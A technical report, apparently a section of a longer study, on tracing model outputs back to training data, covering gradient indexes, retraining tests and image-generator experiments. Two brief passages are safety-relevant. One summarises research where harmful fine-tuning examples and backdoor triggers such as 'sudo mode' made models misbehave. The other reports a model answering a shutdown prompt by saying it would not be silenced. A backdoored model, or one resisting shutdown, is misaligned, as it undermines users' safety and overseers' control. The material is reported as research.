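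The largest saving might come from recording gradients during training, when the software calculates them anyway. Nautiyal (2026), in *Traceprop*, tested this while fine-tuning small add-on layers in existing models. Recording the gradients added 2.6 percent to the training time for a model with 1 billion weights and 11.3 percent for one with 6.9 billion. If the overhead were similar for a full training run at 70 billion weights, building the index would take a small fraction of the compute of a training run, rather than as much as a whole run. That assumption is very uncertain, because the overhead grew between the two models for reasons Nautiyal could not explain, and full training involves far more weights than the add-on layers. The recorded gradients would also reflect the model's state when it was trained on each passage, so an early passage's gradient would come from a model that had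 learned almost nothing.

### Records a developer would need

All of this requires the right records, and a developer must decide to keep most of them before or during training. The sizes below are rough estimates for the 70-billion-weight model.

| Record | Use | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| The exact training text, as tokens | Calculating the gradients | 60 terabytes |
| The order in which the model read the passages | Following or repeating the training run | 60 gigabytes |
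| One checkpoint, with the optimizer's records | Showing what the model had learned at that point | 840 gigabytes |
| The source and author of each passage | Turning a passage into a credit | 1.5 terabytes |

TrackStar and similar methods need only the finished model and its training text, except that TrackStar also uses the optimizer's typical gradient sizes. Methods that follow the course of training need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Quirke and colleagues point out that outsiders have only the final checkpoint for models such as Llama and Qwen. With these models, outsiders can use checkpoint-based methods only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

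Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to want the earlier checkpoints. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, they argue that the path of training contains information that the final weights lose. A text that helped a model learn a skill may have little effect once the model has it. For example, if a children's book taught a model to count, a search based on the finished model might find only advanced mathematics texts.

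Some methods also need the optimizer's records from when the model was trained on a text. The optimizer adjusts each gradient according to earlier ones, so the same page can change the weights by different amounts at different points in training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues note that software has to calculate this adjustment during training. A developer that saved neither the result nor the optimizer's records would have to repeat that part of the run.

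Finding the passage doesn't identify its author. The library dattri-LLM labels each stored gradient with a fingerprint calculated from the passage's tokens. This identifies the passage even if the data is shuffled, but it doesn't contain the author's name, and identical copies from two websites get the same fingerprint. Traceprop stores the name of the source file instead, which is more useful if that name leads to an author. With either tool, identifying the author requires that someone recorded who wrote the text when collecting it.

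Developers also often pack several short documents into one passage to save computation, so one high-scoring passage might contain a recipe, a football report and half a court judgment. For some methods, dattri-LLM and Bergson can divide a passage's score among its tokens. This would show which document mattered, as long as the developer knew where each one began and ended.

Apart from the training text, these records are small compared with the larger indexes in the earlier table. Even 100 checkpoints would take 84 terabytes. A developer that discarded these records saved little money and made later tracing much harder, or impossible if the training text is gone.

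### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, is in some ways easier to trace because it uses much less data. The LoRIF index for Apertus-70B took no more than 400 chip-hours, or about $1,200 at $3 an hour. The results were mixed, with an average score of 2.91 when another language model rated the top example's relevance from 1 to 5.

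In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from their scores. Sources are harder to identify here because the model wrote the text itself, and the answers are lost unless the developer saves them with their scores.

Bergson, a software tool, can calculate a gradient for this kind of training by multiplying each answer's gradient by how far its score is above or below the group's average. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first two push the weights toward similar answers and the last two push them away. Quirke and colleagues also use this calculation to trace a behavior that has no exact wording. Another model scores how strongly each answer shows the behavior. One study used the calculation to find the training examples behind broadly harmful behavior, and removing them reduced the behavior.

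But suppose such a search finds that a chatbot gives the moon's diameter in a friendly tone because it once got a high score for a friendly answer about Mars. That explains the tone but not the figure, which the model probably learned from its main collection of text. Tracing the figure means searching back through post-training to pretraining. Bao and colleagues designed a two-stage formula for this, but they tested it only on models with up to about 3 billion weights.

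Post-training also makes an index go out of date, because each stored gradient was computed for one particular set of weights. When a developer updates its chatbot, it can keep using the old index and accept some error, or run another gradient pass over the whole training set. A company that released four versions a year and wanted an exact index for each would need the equivalent of four extra training runs, even if it never trained a new model from scratch.

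### Training text written by other models

These methods trace an answer to a training text, but not to the source of that text. Suppose a developer asks an older model to write a million short science lessons, then trains a new model on them. One lesson gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If the new model gives that figure, a gradient search might correctly find the lesson, but the older model wrote it. Tracing the figure further back would require the older model's weights and training data, which may belong to another company, and a separate, expensive index for that model.

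The test also becomes harder to define. To measure the effect of one astronomy page, researchers would have to remove it from the older model's training data, retrain that model, have it write the million lessons again, and train the new model on the results. The older model might produce the same figure anyway because the figure also appeared elsewhere in its training data, or it might by chance write about Jupiter instead. An estimate that avoided this retraining would combine the errors from both models. If 100 lessons influenced an answer and each depended on 100 web pages, the list of sources could have 10,000 entries, each based on two uncertain scores.

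Developers can preserve part of the link with little effort if they record it when the text is generated. When a developer has a model rewrite a web page as a lesson, it can save the page's address with the new text. The page's author could then get credit for the facts, though the writers whose work taught the older model to explain things clearly would not. If a model writes a lesson from an instruction alone, there is no page to record. The same is true when a developer unknowingly collects model-written text from the web, and in that case even the older model's name may be missing.

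## Experiments that check attribution by retraining

An index like Google's can find the highest-scoring passages for an answer with little computation, but only retraining can show whether the scores are right. Most single passages have effects too small to measure, so researchers usually remove many at once instead of running the leave-one-out test, which removes only one.

### The linear datamodeling score

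The usual measure of success is the linear datamodeling score, described in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). Researchers pick an answer and draw random subsets of the training data, each missing perhaps 1 percent of the texts. They train a model on each subset and record its loss on the answer. They also predict how much removing the texts changes the loss by adding up the attribution scores of the missing texts. The score is the correlation between the ranking of the subsets by predicted change and the ranking by actual change. It is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

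Suppose a training set has six pages, and a method predicts how the loss on "3,475 kilometers" would change if each page were removed on its own. It would rise by 0.05 without page A, 0.03 without B, 0.02 without C and 0.01 without D, stay the same without E, and fall by 0.01 without F. Researchers then retrain the model four times, leaving out two pages each time.

| Pages left out | Predicted rise | Rank | Actual rise | Rank |
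|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 0.06 | 1 | 0.04 | 2 |
| B and C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.07 | 1 |
| C and E | 0.02 | 3 | 0.01 | 3 |
| D and F | 0.00 | 4 | −0.01 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. For n subsets, the score is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

Four subsets are too few for a reliable test, since random guessing would score 0.8 or more one time in six. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, retrained on 300 subsets. The score also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size, so predictions that were all ten times too large would still score 0.8. It also assumes that the effects of removing different pages add up. In the example, losing B and C together did more harm than predicted, perhaps because both pages give the moon's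 diameter, so removing only one leaves that fact in the other.

### Why two training runs on the same data differ

Training usually starts from random weights and processes the texts in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Even when the starting weights and the order are fixed, small rounding differences between runs can remain. However, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that such differences caused relatively little of the error in their tests.

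This noise limits every attribution method. Ilyas and Engstrom split a method's expected squared error into two parts:

expected error = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results

A better method can reduce the first part. The second comes from randomness in training, and no method that uses only the data can predict it.

Random variation between training runs can greatly lower the linear datamodeling score. Suppose leaving out different subsets typically moves the loss by 0.01, while random variation moves it by 0.05. Even a method that predicted the effect of the data perfectly would then score only about 0.2, which is 0.01 / √(0.01² + 0.05²). Averaging 25 runs for each subset would cut the noise to 0.01 and raise the score to about 0.7, but 300 subsets would then need 7,500 training runs. A low score can therefore result from a bad method or a noisy test.

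Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the noise by fixing the starting weights, the order of the texts and every other source of chance, so the same data always give the same model. Their test therefore shows how one particular model would have turned out with different data, whereas the ordinary test shows what a training set produces on average. An author with a complaint about an existing chatbot presumably cares about that particular model, while someone setting long-term royalty rates might prefer the average.

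### A negative result for influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

In one task, the training set contained 20 examples of a model obeying harmful requests, mixed with harmless examples. After training on such a mixture, Llama 2 obeyed about 90 percent of new harmful requests, up from 0.24 percent. Harmless examples alone barely changed its behavior, so the harmful ones, as a group, caused the change. The researchers checked whether each method ranked a harmful example first when given a harmful answer.

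In a second task, the right source was any training example from the same category as the answer, such as the same emotion or the same kind of arithmetic. The third task involved backdoors, which are trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" that make a model misbehave. For this task, the right source was a training example with the same trigger.

The table shows how often the methods ranked a correct example first for Llama 2. The middle column covers two influence functions and a plain comparison of gradients. The last column covers a much simpler method that compares the model's internal states as it reads two texts.

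| Task | Gradient-based methods | Similarity of internal states |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 40 | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 80 | 29–53% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 250 | 0.1–7% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion | 27–33% | 88.5% |
| Same change to a sentence's grammar | 14–39% | 100% |
| Same kind of arithmetic | 98–99% | 100% |
| Same trigger, one trigger in the data | 72–73% | 100% |
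| Same trigger, five triggers in the data | 26–43% | 100% |

All three gradient-based methods did worse there than picking at random from the set of 250, which would succeed 8 percent of the time. For an answer about insider trading, one method ranked a text about paper recycling first, and the other two ranked an explanation of linear regression first.

Li and colleagues give three causes. The first is approximation error. Influence functions multiply by (H + λI)<sup>−1</sup>, where λ is the damping constant. If most of the Hessian is close to zero, as they argue it is for models fine-tuned with LoRA, this is nearly the same as dividing by λ, and the formula reduces to a plain comparison of gradients. Their results fit this explanation, since the influence function LiSSA and the plain comparison had almost identical scores in most tests.

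The second cause is that the formula requires the model to have reached the lowest loss, and it is hard to tell when a large model has done so. When the researchers repeated the tests at different points in fine-tuning, the gradient-based methods gave poor and unstable results at every point tested.

The third cause, which they call the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in the weights, which may not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved its weights by the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless data barely affected its safety, while the harmful data made it obey nearly every harmful request. This is weak evidence against the formula, which doesn't use distance alone but combines the shift with the gradient of the answer. Two shifts of equal length can have very different effects if they point in different directions.

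The tasks are also based on an assumption about which examples should be influential. In Google's experiments, the passages most relevant to an answer often differed from the ones that affected it most. A similarity method also has an advantage when the correct source is defined as a similar text. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on only the examples that each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the similarity method's selections produced the better models. This shows which examples are good for training, but not how the original model would have behaved without them.

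Li and colleagues didn't test EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used on models with up to 52 billion weights, but Ilyas and Engstrom compared its predictions with the results of real retraining. On a language model with 2 billion weights, EK-FAC predicted the effect of removing data no better than random guessing.

### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, treats all of training as one long formula, from the data to the model's loss on one answer. Each training text gets a multiplier, normally 1, that sets how much it counts. Without needing a Hessian, the software calculates how fast the final loss would change if each multiplier moved slightly away from 1.

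In the earlier example of a model trained on two documents, an astronomy page raised a weight by 0.020, and a travel guide then lowered it by 0.005. Without the astronomy page, the travel guide would have lowered it by only 0.002. If the astronomy page counted 1 percent more, it would raise the weight by an extra 0.0002, but the travel guide would then lower it by an extra 0.00003, so the final weight would be 0.00017 higher. Multiplying that by 100 gives the page's true effect, 0.017, instead of the 0.020 in a log of the changes. This result is exact because the example assumes that the travel guide's effect changes at a steady rate.

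In a real model, the software works backward from the last training step to the first and needs the model's state at every step. Storing every state would take too much space, so the software saves a few and recalculates the rest.

MAGIC predicted the effects of removing training data far better than earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, on about 300,000 examples using LoRA. When they removed a random 1 percent of the examples, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.97. On a small image classifier it scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. MAGIC also predicted the size of each change in loss, while the predictions from EK-FAC and TRAK were not of the right order of magnitude. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20 percent, because the method extrapolates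 in a straight line from small changes.

This is strong evidence against the view that the effects of training data are too tangled for anyone to calculate. But every language-model result in the paper comes from fine-tuning. The tests also remove texts at random, so they don't show how well MAGIC would predict the effect of removing a newspaper's entire archive, whose articles have much in common.

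MAGIC is accurate, but its main drawback is that it is far too expensive for any of the uses that authors, readers or courts have in mind. It needs a separate calculation for each answer, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. At the prices used earlier for a gradient index, training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text costs roughly $11 million. Tracing a single answer would therefore cost $33 million to $55 million, compared with 36 cents for searching an index that already exists. A court with 50 disputed outputs would face a bill of at least $1.6 billion.

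Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by tracing combinations of answers together. One backward calculation can handle a weighted mix of many answers, and a few well-chosen mixes give estimates for all of them. They tested this on a model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. The table shows the results for 500 answers with 1 percent of the passages removed.

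| Backward calculations | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| 500 (one per answer) | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.39 |

Cutting the number of calculations by 80 percent reduced accuracy by almost half. At three to five training runs per calculation, even the version with 100 calculations would use 0.6 to 1 training run per answer.

### Problems with longer training runs

Pretraining from random weights is harder to trace than fine-tuning. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied MAGIC to a model with 86 million weights that learned arithmetic from a mixture of web text and made-up exercises. As the calculation moved backward through the 30,518 training steps, its numbers grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. Over the whole run, they grew by a factor of more than 10<sup>50</sup>, while the usual 32-bit format can hold values only up to about 10<sup>38</sup>. Nearly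 45 percent of the scores were infinite or undefined. When the researchers capped the numbers to prevent this, the linear datamodeling scores for two random seeds were only 0.17 and 0.22. With 12 retrainings per seed, neither score was distinguishable from chance.

Tracing short stretches of training worked much better. On a model with 152 million weights, Lee and colleagues started from saved checkpoints, traced the next 100 steps and retrained only those steps. The scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. But on the smaller model, one 400-step stretch that used less text per step scored −0.08.

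They also found that the scores for individual passages held for only one training run. When they changed the random seed, the amount of text per step or the optimizer and rescored the same passages, the correlation between the old and new rankings was never above 0.09. If authors were paid according to such scores, training again with another random seed would largely change who got paid. The pattern for whole categories of text did carry over between runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts consistently had the most influence, both helpful and harmful. When worked examples were removed from a later stretch of training, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same amount of text was removed at random. This is probably partly because the worked examples shared the test's format. Still, the result suggests that credit could be stable for large units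 of data even if it is not for single pages.

Deng and colleagues studied the sources of error in faster methods that also follow the course of training. The largest source in their setup was that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, while developers mostly use an optimizer called AdamW, whose steps also depend on earlier gradients. The researchers derived a version for AdamW and tested it on models including Llama 3.2 1B, which has about 1 billion weights. In the test, they removed one example from one training step, continued training as before, and compared the change in loss with the prediction.

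| Learning rate for Llama 3.2 1B | AdamW version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.000002 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The figures are rank correlations between predicted and actual effects. Most of the remaining error came from approximating each training step as linear. This error grew with the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and with the number of steps that followed the example. Pretraining uses much higher learning rates and far more steps, so the influence of texts used early in pretraining is probably the hardest to trace.

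### Methods that avoid the Hessian

Several recent methods try to avoid both the Hessian and the long backward calculation. Bayesian influence functions, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, introduced, use many slightly altered copies of the finished model's weights. If the copies that do worse on a training page also do worse on the answer, the page and the answer probably depend on the same features of the weights. The influence is the covariance of the two losses, with a minus sign:

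influence = −Cov(loss on the page, loss on the answer)

Suppose three copies have losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 on an astronomy page and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the moon answer. The losses rise together, with a covariance of 0.02, so the influence is −0.02, which means that giving the page more weight should lower the loss on the answer. Kreer and colleagues compared the method with ordinary influence functions on images and text. Their largest model had about 3 billion weights. They list that size among the method's limitations, along with a limit of about 50 million tokens and uncertainty about the best settings.

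*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) tests training texts in groups, much as labs test pooled blood samples. It assigns each text to 10 of 1,000 groups. For each group, it trains a small add-on that changes the model's internal states as if the model had learned more from that group, then measures how the add-on affects the model's answer. If the add-ons for 10 groups affect the answer and only one text belongs to all 10, that text is the likely source.

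STRIDE works only if each answer depends on few texts. By the researchers' formula, 1,000 groups are enough when about 50 texts matter. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread across many more texts than that, so for many answers there may be no short list for STRIDE to find.

STRIDE's largest quantitative test used a model with 1.38 billion weights, pretrained on 18.2 billion tokens. The test measured how well each method predicted the results of training on 256 subsets, each with 30 percent of the data. STRIDE had the highest linear datamodeling score, but it was only 0.17, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method LoGRA and 0.09 for a keyword comparison. If the test had no noise, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that STRIDE explained about 3 percent of the variation between subsets. Noise may partly explain the low score.

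Dagli and colleagues also applied STRIDE to models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, but only to produce examples. One model completed a sentence about being shut down with a statement that it would not be silenced. STRIDE traced this output to a guide for contractors on what to do when the US government shuts down. Without retraining, it is impossible to tell whether the guide really caused the output or STRIDE made a mistake.

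In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues reverse the usual calculation. They train one copy of the model to make an answer more likely and another to make it less likely, then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. They assume that if learning the answer affects a passage, learning the passage would have affected the answer.

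The researchers tested small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia text and another on 2 million tokens from old books. They mainly used Google's test of one extra training step, but counted both increases and decreases in the answer's probability. For the Wikipedia model, their method's top 20 passages changed that probability by 77 percent on average, compared with 68 percent for passages found by keyword search and 9 percent for random passages. TrackStar's passages changed it by only 10 percent, although the researchers left out TrackStar's correction for features that the questions share.

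They also retrained the book model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages. The loss rose more than when they removed passages chosen by keyword search, TrackStar or a search by meaning. This tests cause directly, but on only four generated sentences.

### Usefulness and agreement as substitutes for retraining

Because retraining takes so much computation, some researchers judge attribution methods by whether their scores are useful. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) do this in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark with three tasks: choosing good training data, finding toxic examples and finding the evidence for a fact. They say that even approximate checks by retraining take hundreds of runs, which is infeasible for larger language models. Their largest models had 8 billion weights.

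No method was best at every task, and simple alternatives, such as a separate model that classifies texts as toxic, sometimes did as well as attribution. The attribution methods also became much worse at picking out toxic examples when Jiao and colleagues added examples of a model politely refusing toxic requests. In the fact-finding task, they replaced some names in the evidence, such as "Microsoft" with "Google", so that methods could not succeed just by matching words.

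These tests help an engineer who wants to clean up a training set, but they are weaker evidence that a method can credit the right sources, because a method can find toxic text just by recognizing toxicity.

Another approach is to check whether different methods agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* compares 12 methods on five tasks, using seven models fine-tuned with LoRA. It measures how similarly two methods rank the same documents, without retraining. Methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately. Agreement between methods of different kinds was low and varied by task, but varied little by model.

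When two methods produce rankings that agree poorly, at least one method is a poor guide to what retraining would show, though we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. If each ranking had a correlation of 0.9 with the true effects, their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.62. A company and an author could each choose a method that favored their side, and without retraining a court would struggle to decide between them.

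### The largest models checked by retraining

For fine-tuning, Gemma 2B is the largest model on which researchers have compared attribution scores with the results of retraining on random subsets. MAGIC scored 0.97 in that test. Researchers have also retrained models with 7 billion weights, but in less strict tests. Kowal and colleagues showed that the examples at the top of their list were useful, but they did not show that the scores were accurate across the whole training set.

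For pretraining, the largest model tested this way is STRIDE's, with 1.38 billion weights, where the best score was 0.17. Even this size is uncertain. Dagli and colleagues describe their 256 subsets as retraining subsets and report using a machine with a single H100 chip. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, training a full-size model on every subset would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At 400 trillion operations per second, one chip would need 11 months. They may have spent that long or used other machines, but they may also have trained the subset models for less time than the original.

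Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 42,000 times as much computation as training STRIDE's model. Repeating the test at that scale with 256 subsets, each containing 30 percent of the training data, would take as much computation as 77 full runs and cost about $850 million. The MIT study of image generators avoided retraining by switching off components of a purpose-built model, but that method doesn't work for a model trained in the ordinary way.

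A developer with saved checkpoints could afford a narrower test, like the one Lee and colleagues ran on 100 steps at a time. If each step used 16 million tokens, retraining the 70-billion-weight model for 100 steps would cost about $1,200, and 48 repetitions would cost less than $60,000. This would show whether attribution works at that size for text the model had just been trained on, but not whether anyone can trace an answer to a page from a trillion tokens earlier in training.

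## The MIT finding that single sources stop mattering as training data grow

Retraining a commercial model thousands of times is too expensive, so when attribution scores are low it is hard to tell whether the method has failed or there was no single source to find. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoided this problem by building image generators from which they could remove any training picture exactly. The more pictures a generator had trained on, the less removing any one of them changed its output. They call this attribution decay and conclude that tracing an image to one picture, person or artist is "practically impossible" with today's generators. This is the best experimental evidence for a limit in principle, because a better method can't find an effect that doesn't exist.

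### Removing a picture without retraining

The study used diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator. During training, software adds random noise to pictures and the model learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step. Dai and Gifford kept the noise and any prompt the same each time, so only the training data differed.

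They made each picture once with the full generator, then once more for each unit of data, with that unit left out. The counterfactual radius is the largest difference between the original picture and any of the others. If leaving out each of six units in turn changes the picture by 2, 3, 1, 9, 2 and 4, the radius is 9. A radius close to zero means that leaving out any single unit barely changes the picture.

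To leave units out with little computation, Dai and Gifford divided the generator into components, trained each one separately on part of the data, and averaged their predictions at every step. They call this a diffusion ensemble. Each unit of data has a binary code with one digit per component, which is 1 if the component trains on that unit and 0 if it does not. Four components are enough for six units if every code has exactly two ones.

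| Unit | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing A means switching off components 1 and 2. Component 3 was trained on B, D and F, and component 4 on C, E and F, so the remaining components cover all the other five units but not A. Since every code has the same number of ones, switching off one unit's components could completely remove another unit only if their codes were identical, and no two are.

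Each extra component nearly doubles the number of codes. Four components allow six codes, 22 allow 705,432, and 33 would allow more than a billion. The number of components therefore grows only as the logarithm of the number of units, while the leave-one-out test needs a new training run for every unit. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023) describes an early version of the design, meant to help researchers find influential training pictures.

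The removal is exact, but it also disturbs the rest of the generator, so the design is better at ruling a source out than at showing that it was a cause. In most of the ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier preprint of the study, each component trained on about half the data, so removing one unit switched off about half the components. In the six-unit example, removing A takes F from two components out of four to two out of two, which doubles F's weight in the average. If the picture stays the same, A was not needed, but a change could come from either A's absence or F's greater weight.

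### Larger training sets, smaller effects

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections: handwritten digits, clothing, two sets of small photographs, celebrity faces, faces in museum artworks, and paintings. They generated 25 to 100 images with each ensemble and measured the radius in two main ways. They compared images pixel by pixel, and they compared them using OpenCLIP, software that gives images with similar content similar lists of numbers.

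By both measures, the average radius fell as the training set grew. The decline roughly followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in data shrank the radius by about the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, training-set size accounted for 85 percent of the variation between ensembles in the pixel measure and 59 percent in the content measure. The decline is notable because the radius is the largest of all the changes, and a larger training set has more units whose removal could produce a big change.

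The researchers also checked several other explanations, and found that the radius still fell.

| Possible explanation | Check | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off components distorts the results | Complete models, each retrained without one image | 256 and 1,024 digits |
| One image is a smaller share of a larger set | Images in 96 groups, removed one group at a time | 256 to 8,192 digits |
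| Models see each image in a small set more often | The same number of passes over both sets | 10,627 and 162,770 faces |
| Generators that follow text prompts behave differently | Ensembles trained with prompts | 712 to 162,770 faces |

The first check required training 1,282 models, one for each omitted image at the two sizes and two with no image omitted. This check and a repeat with pictures of clothing confirm the trend, but only for small sets of simple images. The check doesn't establish that switching off components gives the same results as retraining. In the 2024 preprint, Dai and Gifford compared the two approaches indirectly, by counting how often the eight most influential training images overlapped with the eight most similar ones. The two groups overlapped for 272 of 1,024 generated images with the ensemble and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance.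 The two approaches therefore behave alike overall, but they may disagree about a particular image.

In the second check, which is the most informative, each removal took out about 1 percent of the data, or two to three digits from the smallest set and about 85 from the largest. Removing the 85 still tended to have less effect than removing the two or three. But the researchers had assigned the digits to groups at random, so each removal probably left many similar digits behind. Removing the same share of related data, such as every picture of a particular building, could have a much larger effect.

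Decay also appeared when a unit was all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. Six of the ensembles trained on photographs of people, and the radius was much smaller for the largest training set than for the smallest. The result for artists is weaker. It comes from only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 museum artworks by 744 artists and the other on 50,000 artworks from a different collection. The radius was far smaller for the larger set, and the difference was statistically significant, but some of it may come from the pictures themselves rather than the amount of training data, since one collection contains only faces and the other contains all kinds of paintings.

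A power law never reaches zero, so whether an image counts as unattributable depends on how small a change one is willing to ignore. To look for images with a radius of exactly zero, the researchers trained an ensemble on digits made up of only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical in every pixel whichever unit was removed. The units were large: according to the preprint, each was one of 190 random groups of about 316 digits. But each component of this ensemble saw only a tenth of the data, so removing a unit switched off two of the 20 components instead of half, which made it easier for a digit to stay unchanged. The 14 cases prove that completely unattributable images exist. The word "often" in the paper's title depends on the much larger number of images that change only slightly.

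Commercial image generators train on up to about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble in the study. In the preprint, Dai and Gifford extrapolated their power law to 100 million images and predicted changes too small to see. That seems likely for a typical image, but the law describes averages, and there are exceptions. Dai and Gifford accept that commercial generators sometimes produce near-copies of training images, at a rate of about one in a million. Memorized text is a similar exception for language models.

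### Why resemblance is a poor guide to cause

People usually trace a generated image by looking for the training picture it most resembles. Dai and Gifford tested this method by removing that picture, generating the image again, and comparing the new image with the collection, including the removed picture. If the removed picture is still the closest match, the resemblance evidently didn't depend on it.

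Small random changes can also alter which picture is closest, so the researchers corrected for them by repeating the test with a randomly chosen unit removed. If the closest match stays the same in 60 percent of cases when they remove that match, and in 80 percent when they remove a random unit, the false attribution rate is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75 percent.

The generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced an image whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works changed the image considerably. The generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced an image whose closest match was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works left the image almost unchanged. In two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing, the false attribution rate rose almost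 steadily with the number of training images.

"False" here means the generator didn't need that picture. If it had learned from 100 similar landscapes, choosing Jones's painting would count as false even though it belonged to the group that influenced the output. The high rates are good evidence against paying only the owner of the closest match, but they don't show that similar pictures as a group had no effect.

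Methods designed to find which training images caused an output can disagree widely. In tests for *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026), almost no method shared more than 35 percent of its top results with any other. Attribution decay could explain some of this disagreement, because if hundreds of images have tiny, nearly equal effects, small errors will determine which ones rank first. The disagreement could also come from poor methods.

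Similarity can still be useful to people who generate images or music. *AI-tribution* (Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that shows users of a music generator which training songs are most similar to its output. In 30-minute sessions with 26 musicians, media makers and listeners, the response was overwhelmingly positive. Music generators rarely produce near-copies, so the researchers partly staged the sessions to show everyone a memorized song as well as similar and dissimilar ones. A musician could use the tool to check for accidental copying or to discover a related artist. It would be less suitable for royalties, because a song can sound similar without having influenced the output. In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025) try to get closer to measuring influence with unlearning, which alters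 a finished model to make it forget particular material.

### When each of several sources would have been enough

Dai and Gifford cite the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analyzed causes in terms of what would have happened without them. This approach has a well-known problem with overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the same effect. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, the house would have burned without the first fire and also without the second, but it would be strange to conclude that neither fire helped cause the damage.

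Training data can work the same way. Suppose ten pages give the moon's diameter, and a model can learn it from any one of them. The leave-one-out test gives each page a score of zero, but a model trained without any of the ten wouldn't learn the fact.

Dai told MIT that if no single removal changes an output, attributing the output to any one piece of data makes little sense. Gifford went further, describing outputs that "have nothing to do with any individual piece of training data". The experiments support Dai's statement better, because a picture may have contributed to an output even if removing it doesn't change the result.

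Single effects might also be very small because a thousand pages each contribute a little. Suppose two models each give the correct diameter a probability of 80 percent when trained on all the relevant pages and 10 percent when trained on none. The first has ten relevant pages, any one of which is sufficient, so the probability stays at 80 percent until the last one is removed. The second has a thousand, with equal effects on the loss. Removing one lowers the probability to about 79.8 percent, and removing 500 lowers it to 28 percent. Leaving out one page at a time would barely change the probability in either model, but removing larger and larger groups would show the difference between them.

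Dai and Gifford left such removals out of the study, and the ensemble is poorly suited to them. In the six-unit example, removing A and B leaves only component 4, which was not trained on D, so D is removed as well. Removing A and F leaves no components. With 22 components each trained on half the data, each removal eliminates about half of the remaining components, so typically none or one would be left after five units. To test a publisher's whole archive, a developer would have to treat it as one unit from the start.

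The preprint includes one test with large, meaningful units. The researchers treated all the examples of each digit as one unit, so they could remove every 7, for example. The generators then produced the removed digit less often, whether the researchers switched off components or retrained without that digit. This is good evidence that data can matter as a group even in a model where single images have little effect.

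Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because the features a model learns are spread over many training images, so the others make up for any that are missing. If they are right, removing duplicates from a training set might make outputs easier to attribute, although it usually reduces memorization. CCIA, by contrast, had told the Copyright Office that repetition can make a work's contribution identifiable. Both could be true, because a speech on 1,000 websites is easy to recognize when a model reproduces it, but the model could have done so without any particular website's copy.

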